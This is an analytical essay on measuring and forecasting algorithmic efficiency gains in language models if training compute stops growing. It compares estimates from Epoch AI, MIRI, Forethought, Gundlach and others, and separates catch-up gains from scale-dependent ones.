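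Scher and the commenter also debated what counts as a saving. Scher accepted that newer models' scores can overstate their general ability, because these models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests, and sometimes on the test questions themselves. They disagreed more about reasoning models, which do more computation for each answer and so need less training for a given score. Scher counts this as ordinary progress, like the invention of the transformer, and thinks running costs are usually too small to matter. In one experiment, language models found working software exploits for about $24 each. The commenter replied that running costs do matter on the hardest tasks that are commercially useful today. In a flat-compute forecast, whether they matter depends on the scenario. If only the final training run is capped, developers can use as much compute as they like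 on answers, but if the world's chip stock is frozen, long answers take chips away from other uses.

Estimated rates have long been sensitive to the chosen score. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (Ho, 2024) gives the example of image classifiers, where the estimated time for the required compute to halve can differ tenfold between accuracy levels.

### The prediction for September 2026

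Scher also made a testable prediction, using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the baseline. That model, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute used by any model to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. His critic guessed 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall instead of a 20-fold one, so in practice they disagreed very little.

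The date has passed, but a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 4.0 in January 2026, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. VentureBeat reported that the company had dropped three widely used tests, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job in many steps. After a smaller update in August, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63, so no model had reached 65 on that version with any amount of compute. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model scores, warns that score differences between versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

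A fairer test is to find the cheapest model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a common scale. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page lists V3.2-Exp at 32.9, apparently on version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists it at 144 on Epoch's capabilities index, which Artificial Analysis's revisions don't affect.

Small models have clearly improved a lot. Willison (2026) notes that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. But a small model doesn't necessarily take little compute to train. If Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen2.5, the C ≈ 6ND rule gives about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is not much less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used and is above the top of Scher's interval. With that many tokens, 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP could only train a model with fewer than 2 billion active parameters. Perhaps a model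 of that size now matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Scher's prediction remains unresolved because there are no reliable compute figures for the best small models.

### Estimating the slope of the curve

A statistical model can use all the data at once, at the price of stronger assumptions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put models and tests on a single scale:

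score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (not compute, as in earlier formulas), D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gave an estimated capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year.

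They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Estimating k required families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. For models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

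This estimate rests on only twelve Llama models. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical error, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. They also estimated k from all models with known compute, which gives 2.7×. That is probably too low, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the fit counts some of the benefit of better methods as an effect of compute. A regression on compute and release date together gives 20× (7× to 40×), but it also has difficulty separating the effect of compute from that of better methods. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that such regressions can also be wrong in either direction if labs with better algorithms tend to use more or less compute than their rivals.

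Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the teacher's. Scher thinks this is a mistake when measuring catch-up, since anyone trying to catch up will use existing models. Including them made little difference, giving a rate of 5× a year. But labs often don't say whether they used distillation, so some distilled models probably stayed in the data. Even excluding every distilled model would leave other sources of catch-up, such as a first model that used more compute than it needed.

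In an appendix, Ho, Denain and colleagues repeat the line-fitting method on ten overlapping bands of capability. The results range from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of around 10×, and they consider these less reliable than their main estimate. As an example of what can go wrong, they note that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were a monthly trend, it would come to 5¹², or about 244 million×, a year.

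The same appendix also measures how the best capability rises among models trained with roughly equal compute, which is closer to what a flat-compute forecast needs. The gains range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. The median is 0.4, equivalent to about 11× more compute at the average Llama slope. Most of the 19 compute levels are far below the frontier, where developers could learn from larger models. Only two, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, are near the size of the largest known run. Gains there are 1.2 units a year, but the two compute ranges overlap and contain only three models each.

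The main model also implies a gain of about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, a little over half of the 0.55 units by which the frontier rose. The equation assumes that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged, so they help runs of every size equally and the surviving fraction is 1 by assumption. The estimate therefore doesn't establish that a little over half of all progress would continue if training compute stopped growing. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they had too little data to test the assumption.

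### Epoch's best guess

Epoch AI later surveyed these estimates and settled on about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This figure is meant to include post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. The survey also lists an estimate of about 3× a year based on time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete.

The number is a judgment, and its author says it might change from day to day. "Several times a year" is better supported than any exact figure, because different methods all support it. A comparison of two OpenAI models does too. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from this Epoch AI estimates a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

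Evidence on post-training is much weaker because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI lists a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on GPQA and MATH, but that was a single step, not a yearly rate. Anthropic has informally estimated 3× a year for post-training, without explaining the estimate.

A rate of ten times a year also looks high given how little the models' designs have changed. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 divides work among its parameters differently and has several other refinements, but the two designs are still recognisably similar. Epoch AI thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale, such as the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design, explain much of the discrepancy.

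### What the gains consist of

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that Qwen3 performs vastly better than Llama 2 mainly because of its data, since the two have almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure internet forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures performance on them.

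He draws on his experience in the field and admits that he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes an experiment that would settle much of the question by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute every time, to see whether the change in design or the change in data matters more. According to Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek's V4 Flash went from 40 to 50 points between its April and July versions, which share the same architecture. Better data could explain the gain, which would fit his argument, but so could more training.

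Better data can help weaker models catch up or advance the frontier. Text written by a stronger model mainly helps weaker ones. Worked solutions from human experts, or simulated websites where a model can practise, can also improve the best model, and labs wouldn't spend billions of dollars on them otherwise. Millidge guesses that spending on data may be growing as fast as spending on compute, though from a much lower base. If so, part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress depends on data spending, which could also stop growing.

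In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) tried to break down the total. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model, so the numbers are rough.

| Source of improvement | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Core learning methods, apart from the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data | Perhaps 10× since 2018, about 30% a year |
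| Methods that let models take in much longer texts | Probably very important, not quantified |
| Optimisation for particular chips and training setups | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, but with a ceiling |
| Data, including distillation | Important, not quantified |
| Human feedback, reasoning training, images and tools | Important, but not really measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6× of this, learning methods for 5×, optimisation for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Removing hardware leaves 100×, or 1.9× a year. Also removing optimisation, which mostly gets more operations out of a chip rather than reducing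 the number a model needs, leaves 40×, or 1.7× a year. Better data makes up more than half of that 40×, measured in orders of magnitude. The split is a guess, but the total shows that catch-up on an old, modest capability can be much slower than 16× a year.

Byrnes also suspects that some quoted rates count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei put algorithmic progress at perhaps 4× a year in 2025. Suppose a lab buys more chips and can at first use only 40% of their peak speed, down from 60% before, until its engineers restore the 60%. The lab might call that a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but multiplying it by the growth in chips would count it twice.

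A commenter on the first version of Byrnes's essay disputed several of its numbers, including a 20× gain from optimisation. The commenter put that gain at about 2× at most, because large training runs used 30% of their chips' peak speed in one 2019 system, later reached a high of 55%, and used 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Byrnes accepted that much of the optimisation work only keeps efficiency from falling as clusters grow. In a forecast that holds chips fixed, little gain remains from this source, since a lab already at 40% of peak speed could improve by at most 2.5×.

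The commenter thought Byrnes was too pessimistic about learning methods. Byrnes had relied on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that tested only a few innovations, while the commenter counted more than 40, including the training algorithm Muon, which is worth about 2× by itself. Gundlach replied that their study deliberately stopped in mid-2023. Byrnes raised his estimate for this category from 3–5× to 10×.

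The commenter's other example was Gopher, a 2021 Google DeepMind model that reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed. The commenter saw this as a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data had about 20 times more text from books. Both explanations fit, so it is hard to separate the effects of methods and data. Because the older model was more efficient, the gap had more to do with differences between labs than with progress over time.

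### Why the surviving fraction is still missing

Some of the quoted rates are catch-up rates because the researcher fixed a level of capability and measured how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. The others come from equations in which catch-up gains and gains that advance the frontier are the same.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Range | Relation to catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, lines through the cheapest models | 16× median, 57× weighted average | 2× to 200× around the author's own 20× | Catch-up by construction |
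| Ho, Denain and colleagues, lines through the cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× | Catch-up by construction |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, Llama slopes | 6× | 1× to 50× | Assumed equal to frontier gains |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× | Assumed equal to frontier gains |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, scaling law for perplexity | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Assumed equal to frontier gains |
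| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | Catch-up by definition, drawing on both kinds of estimate |

Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without raising the frontier. Any rate that includes gains from distillation therefore overstates progress at the frontier. The size of the overstatement is unknown because developers don't reveal which models they distilled.

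The surviving fraction is the rate of frontier-advancing gains divided by the catch-up rate, both in orders of magnitude. Estimating the frontier-advancing rate requires separate evidence. If that rate were 3× a year, the surviving fraction would be 27% using MIRI's weighted average as the catch-up rate, 40% using its median and 48% using Epoch's best guess. A forecaster who applied the 27% to the traditional 3× rate would project progress of only 1.3× a year, instead of the assumed 3×.

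## Gains that depend on the scale of training

A researcher would measure frontier-advancing gains by comparing old and new methods in equally large runs. Historical estimates can't make this comparison cleanly because compute grew throughout the years they cover. Ho and colleagues assume that a better method has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the run. But some of the most important methods help large runs far more than small ones. Part of the historical rate of gains may therefore come from growth in compute, and that part would disappear if compute stopped growing.

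### How one invention can look like many

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the compute an old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. A scale-independent method has the same gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP as at 10²⁵. The gain of a scale-dependent method changes with the size of the training run, and is usually greater for larger runs.

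*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose a transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time, in training runs of the size labs could afford in 2018. In the much larger runs of 2025, it is 10N times as efficient. A lab switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing for seven years except to buy more chips. An analyst who measures its models against LSTMs will find that algorithmic efficiency rose another tenfold after the switch, or 39% a year, although nobody at the lab invented anything.

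The effect follows from the exponents in the scaling laws. Suppose the loss above its floor is a/C^p with the old method and b/C^q with the new one. For a run that uses the new method and C FLOP, the gain is

G(C) = k × C^(q/p − 1)

where k is a constant that depends on a, b and p. If the exponents are equal, the gain is k at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute. When compute stops growing, so does the gain. The lab keeps the advantage it already has, and any further improvement has to come from another method.

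### Tests on small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed.

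| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| AdamW training algorithm instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× to 1.87×, depending on the version of the paper |
| Rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original method | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale the signal | 1.09× |
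| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Under 1.05× |

These gains shrink further when combined. The team built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, encoding of word order and training schedule. Based on the product of the individual gains, the modern version should have been 3.43 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. This is probably because each set of components works well together, so an old part does more damage in a new model than in the model it came from. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate the combined gain.

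Even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100× of the 22,000× at small scale. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the loss of each design. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the two transformers improve at nearly the same rate while the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

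The other scale-dependent change concerns how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from published scaling laws, without training new models. Their formula gives essentially no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP and a gain of about 7× at 10²³ FLOP.

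At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the Grok 4 run, the same formula gives a gain of about 270×. An analyst who used the 2020 rule as a baseline would count all of it as algorithmic progress. Few people would agree, because the gain comes from correcting a mistake that no lab would still be making at that scale, since the waste would have become obvious long before.

### Adding up the gains

Applying these results to a trend line for the compute of notable AI models gives a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM by 2025. The switch to transformers accounts for 846× and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10×, which together make up 91% of the total in logarithmic terms. The rest comes from the four newer components, which contribute 1.33×, and from mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token and are assumed to contribute 2×.

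For 2012 to 2023, the period Ho and colleagues studied, the total is 6,930×, or 2.23× a year. The original 22,000× is about 3 times larger, and better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could account for the difference.

The totals are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. By the C ≈ 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, while the trend line reaches 2 × 10²³ in 2025. Small errors in the exponents grow over those six orders of magnitude. A later revision of the paper includes a sensitivity analysis with a lower central total of 3,360× for 2012 to 2023. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, so that conclusion is much more reliable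 than the totals.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap or even change the exponent. The earlier evidence they review is mixed. One study of speech models found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, while another found little difference between pure transformers and designs that combine transformers with LSTMs.

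The original estimate may also not have made the error that these experiments suggest. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that Ho and colleagues had data on many models of different sizes from every year after 2018, so if later models had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a statistical fit should have shown no progress. That is right in principle, but the fit can't separate the effects of size and date well. According to the same essay, Anson Ho, the estimate's first author, has since endorsed the main point of the new experiments.

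Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the baseline. They consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same methods. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A 63% annual gain is 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.48 for the commonly quoted 3×. On these figures, more than 40% of the quoted rate could appear without any new inventions, provided that compute kept growing.

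### What remains at constant compute

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in training compute. Along the actual path of growing compute, efficiency rose 21,400×, which implies a doubling roughly every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions raised it only 155×, which implies a doubling roughly every 13 months. On a logarithmic scale, the gain at constant compute is about half the gain along the actual path (log₁₀ 155 is 2.19 and log₁₀ 21,400 is 4.33).

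The fraction of progress that survives depends on the level at which compute stays constant, so a forecast can't simply use this half, which would reduce 3× a year to about 1.7×. Suppose labs had already had 2 × 10²³ FLOP for a training run in 2017 and never got any more. By the same accounting, switching from LSTMs to the methods of 2025 would have gained them the full 21,400×. The inventions were worth less at 10¹⁸ FLOP because the runs were much smaller than those at today's frontier.

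The 155× also includes the switch to transformers, which today's labs made long ago. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about 2.7× at any scale to mixture-of-experts models and the four newer components, and almost nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP to the Chinchilla correction. Most of the rest, between 50× and 60×, must come from the switch to transformers. The last two rows below leave out that switch and are simple arithmetic from the published components.

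| Changes included | Training compute | Gain, 2017–2025 | Yearly rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes since the LSTM | Growing to 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 21,400× | 3.5× | 7 months |
| All changes since the LSTM | Constant at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Changes since the early transformer | Constant at 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 25× | 1.5× | 21 months |
| The same without the Chinchilla correction | Constant at any level | 2.7× | 1.13× | 68 months |

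In logarithmic terms, the surviving fraction is 51% in the second row, 32% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The fourth row is closest to the situation of a lab that stops increasing its training compute today, because such a lab already uses a transformer and balances model size and data sensibly.

The fourth row is still too pessimistic to use as a forecast. It counts only a handful of innovations from eight years of research and leaves out better data, reinforcement learning, methods for longer texts and newer training algorithms such as Muon. It also makes no allowance for another invention as important as the transformer. But it shows how little of the measured progress came from a steady flow of small, general improvements, which people usually imagine when they extend the 3× a year into the future.

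The compute levels also need correcting, because the trend line's 2 × 10²³ FLOP is typical of notable models, while the Grok 4 run was 2,500 times larger. If the fitted exponents held at that scale, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be about 20 times larger than the 846× in the calculation. A lab that already uses transformers would gain nothing from that increase.

### Experts, data and reinforcement learning

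The assumed 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues took it from several earlier comparisons and treated it as the same at every scale, while noting that the evidence was uncertain. Forethought cites two studies of how these models scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7× gain over ordinary transformers at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but both studies find that the gain keeps growing with compute.

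If the gains from mixture-of-experts models were larger, more of the past progress would depend on scale, and the historical rate would be a worse guide to progress under flat compute. But the gain at a fixed, large amount of compute would also be higher, because labs adopted these models after the transformer. If the true figure is 7× instead of 2×, the third row of the table rises from 25× to about 89×, or from 1.5× to 1.75× a year. Under a compute freeze, labs might still gain something from better ways to divide a model into experts, but they would no longer gain from applying current methods to bigger runs.

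Data filtering may become less useful as runs grow. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but hurts when it is abundant, so a developer with enough compute should not filter at all. If so, some gains measured in small runs overstate the benefit at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues mention a large comparison of training datasets in which the best gave a claimed 10× gain, but most common web datasets were within 3× of each other. Those runs used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, so it is unclear from them whether the gains last at 10²⁶.

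The most important recent gains have come from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, but the evidence on whether these gains depend on scale is poor. A model must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, which suggests that the method hardly works for models below a certain size. Small models also seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought expects the method to depend on scale to some degree, but acknowledges that nobody has measured its compute-equivalent gain at different model sizes.

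Such an experiment would be difficult to design. Reinforcement learning comes at the end of training, so its results also depend on the developer's earlier choices of data and training methods. Its main value may lie in skills that carry over to unfamiliar problems, and researchers have no agreed way to measure those skills. A forecaster who applies a scale discount from pre-training to all AI progress is therefore guessing about reinforcement learning, which has recently been the most important part of that progress.

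### Sorting innovations by scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if computing power stopped growing. They classified an innovation as compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and as compute-dependent if its main benefits appear only at high compute. They then estimated the gains from published results and tested several methods on two small versions of GPT-2.

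| Method | Class | Gain from published results | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention, in which each token uses only some of the earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
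| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention, which runs faster without saving operations | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that compute-independent methods would allow some progress even if compute stopped growing, although the largest historical gains were compute-dependent. The published results support this conclusion better than their own experiments do. Both models in the experiments trained for the same number of steps, so the larger run used only about twice the compute of the smaller one, far too narrow a range to establish how a method scales.

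Within that range, the combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell from 3.48× to 1.80×. The decline probably becomes less steep beyond that range, since all the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning. If it continued at the same rate, very little of the gain would remain at the frontier. Among the dependent methods, sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model. By the paper's definition, their gains should therefore be above 1×, but the paper lists them as slightly below.

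Henry Josephson, a member of the team, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain. This is closer than it seems to the figure of about 90% from Gundlach and colleagues. Multiplying the published gains in the table gives roughly 670× to 3,900× for the dependent methods and 2.8× for the independent ones. The independent part is negligible as a simple ratio, but in orders of magnitude, which is how gains compound, the dependent share is 86% to 89%.

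The two studies share some weaknesses, so their agreement is only modest support for their estimates. In both, the transformer is the largest single source of scale-dependent gain, and both leave out post-training. Still, they reached similar shares by different methods, one using scaling experiments and the other mainly published comparisons.

### Why the frontier may hold more than the past suggests

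Forethought points out that this evidence, usually taken as a reason for pessimism about progress under flat compute, can also be a reason for optimism. If some methods work only above a certain scale, each increase in compute adds new methods for researchers to find. Past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is evidence about the methods that work at small scale. Labs have been able to train at 10²⁶ FLOP for only a short time and may have found few of the methods that work there.

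A new method whose advantage grows with scale would raise the frontier even under flat compute. For example, a successor to the transformer might be no better than the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP, but improve on it with scale as fast as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The gain would be about 15× at 10²³ FLOP and about 400× in a run the size of Grok 4, which is more than five years of progress at 3× a year. The lab would get the whole gain in its first full-sized run, without more chips. The deduction for scale removes only the growth in the value of methods that labs already use.

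Larger gains should also be easier to notice. In 2017, a badly built transformer might have had trouble beating a carefully tuned LSTM, but in a run of today's size it would win by a wide margin. Forethought also draws an analogy with human evolution. The human brain is mostly a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that no other primate can. A larger model may likewise leave more room for new methods.

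This dependence on scale makes past progress a less reliable guide, but it does not establish that future gains will be larger. No one knows how much improvement remains to be found at 10²⁶ FLOP, and if compute stops growing, researchers will start to use up those gains without getting access to the ones that require larger runs. They may also fail to find some of the available gains, because a method that helps only in large runs can look useless in small tests. The severity of this problem depends on the compute available for experiments. Large scale-dependent gains appear to be rare. Gundlach and colleagues identified two between 2012 and 2023, and mixture-of-experts models are probably a third. Five years of flat compute could easily pass without another, or a single discovery could make every forecast based on small, steady gains too low.

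### Why the two deductions should not be multiplied

A forecaster has two reasons to discount quoted rates of algorithmic progress. Some gains only help developers catch up, and some came from applying existing methods in ever larger runs. Estimating the fraction of the quoted rate that remains after each discount and multiplying the two may not work, because each problem affects some estimates more than others.

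The 3× a year from Ho and colleagues is the estimate most likely to be inflated by growth in compute, because it covers years in which labs replaced LSTMs with transformers while compute grew about a millionfold. Distillation probably matters much less for this estimate, since few of those models learned from stronger ones. The reverse is true of MIRI's 16× a year, which comes from lines through the models trained with the least compute. The runs on those lines get smaller over time, so growth in compute can't inflate the rate, and applying the one-half from Forethought's comparison would correct an error that the estimate doesn't contain.

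MIRI's case for restricting research as well as large training runs relies partly on the 3× rate. Forethought argues that if most past progress depended on scale, this rate is too high under a training cap, so the cap alone would work better than MIRI expects and the case for a research ban is weaker. This argument is reasonable for progress beyond the old frontier, but not for the catch-up period before it, when progress could be much faster than 3× a year.

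Some gains are both catch-up gains and scale-dependent. Suppose a lab follows the 2020 rule in a very large run and trains a model that is too big for its data. Two years later, a rival corrects the balance and reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute. A forecaster removing either kind of gain would exclude this tenfold reduction. It is a catch-up gain because it reproduced an existing capability and the original run had wasted compute, and it is scale-dependent because the mistake wasted much compute only in large runs.

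Suppose an estimate finds a total gain of 1,000×, or three orders of magnitude, with one each from distillation, the Chinchilla correction and new methods that also work at the frontier. Excluding catch-up gains removes distillation and the correction, which leaves one-third of the orders of magnitude. Excluding scale-dependent gains removes only the correction, which leaves two-thirds. Multiplying these fractions leaves two-ninths of the three orders of magnitude, a gain of 4.6×. This is lower than the true frontier-advancing gain of 10× because the multiplication removes part of the Chinchilla correction twice.

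Multiplying can also remove too little. If the catch-up deduction had excluded only distillation, each deduction would leave two-thirds of the gains, and the product, four-ninths, would overstate the one-third that survives both. The correct procedure is to list the gains, remove each one that fails either test, and add up the rest in orders of magnitude. Where the data don't allow this, directly comparing models trained with the same frontier-sized compute is better than combining two deductions, because the comparison excludes both kinds of gain.

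## Gains at the frontier without more training compute

No lab has published a comparison of old and new methods in frontier training runs of equal size, so the evidence comes from small controlled experiments, statistical studies of many models, and a few large models that happened to use similar amounts of compute.

### Old and new recipes with equal compute

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, is the cleanest test but also the smallest. The team combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained each combination on equal budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data was equivalent to using 12× more compute, and switching recipes was equivalent to using 3.7× more. Together, the two changes gave a gain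 of about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year, well short of the 44× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Growth in compute can't explain this improvement, and distillation probably explains little of it, since the team didn't test synthetic data. But the runs were 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Many changes to model design exist to keep very large runs stable, so they show little benefit at this size. Careful data selection, by contrast, may help less in large runs. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how far developers can filter it. The result is a useful check on the usual estimate of 3× a year, but it is weak evidence about the frontier.

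### Dividing performance among its sources

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used existing models instead. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Their regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

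y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term measures progress shared by the whole field, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage (its "secret sauce"), and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Moving from the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) to the last (July 2024 to March 2025) adds 0.69, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. The midpoints of these periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5× a year. But the effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress between the middle period and the last.

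Mertens and colleagues compared the best models from the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between them. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer advantages 0.3, while model-specific effects subtracted 1.3. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate.

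That conclusion depends heavily on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. The study uses 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10²⁷) FLOP, a figure from the website LifeArchitect. Two other estimates are much lower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which at 40% utilisation gives between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

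With this lower figure and the same coefficients, compute accounts for 1.9 of the 2.5, rather than all of it. The other 0.6 is equivalent to about 6× more compute over 19 months, or 3× a year.

The study's figure of 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute also has a questionable starting point, Llama 2 70B, which was never at the frontier. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was much better.

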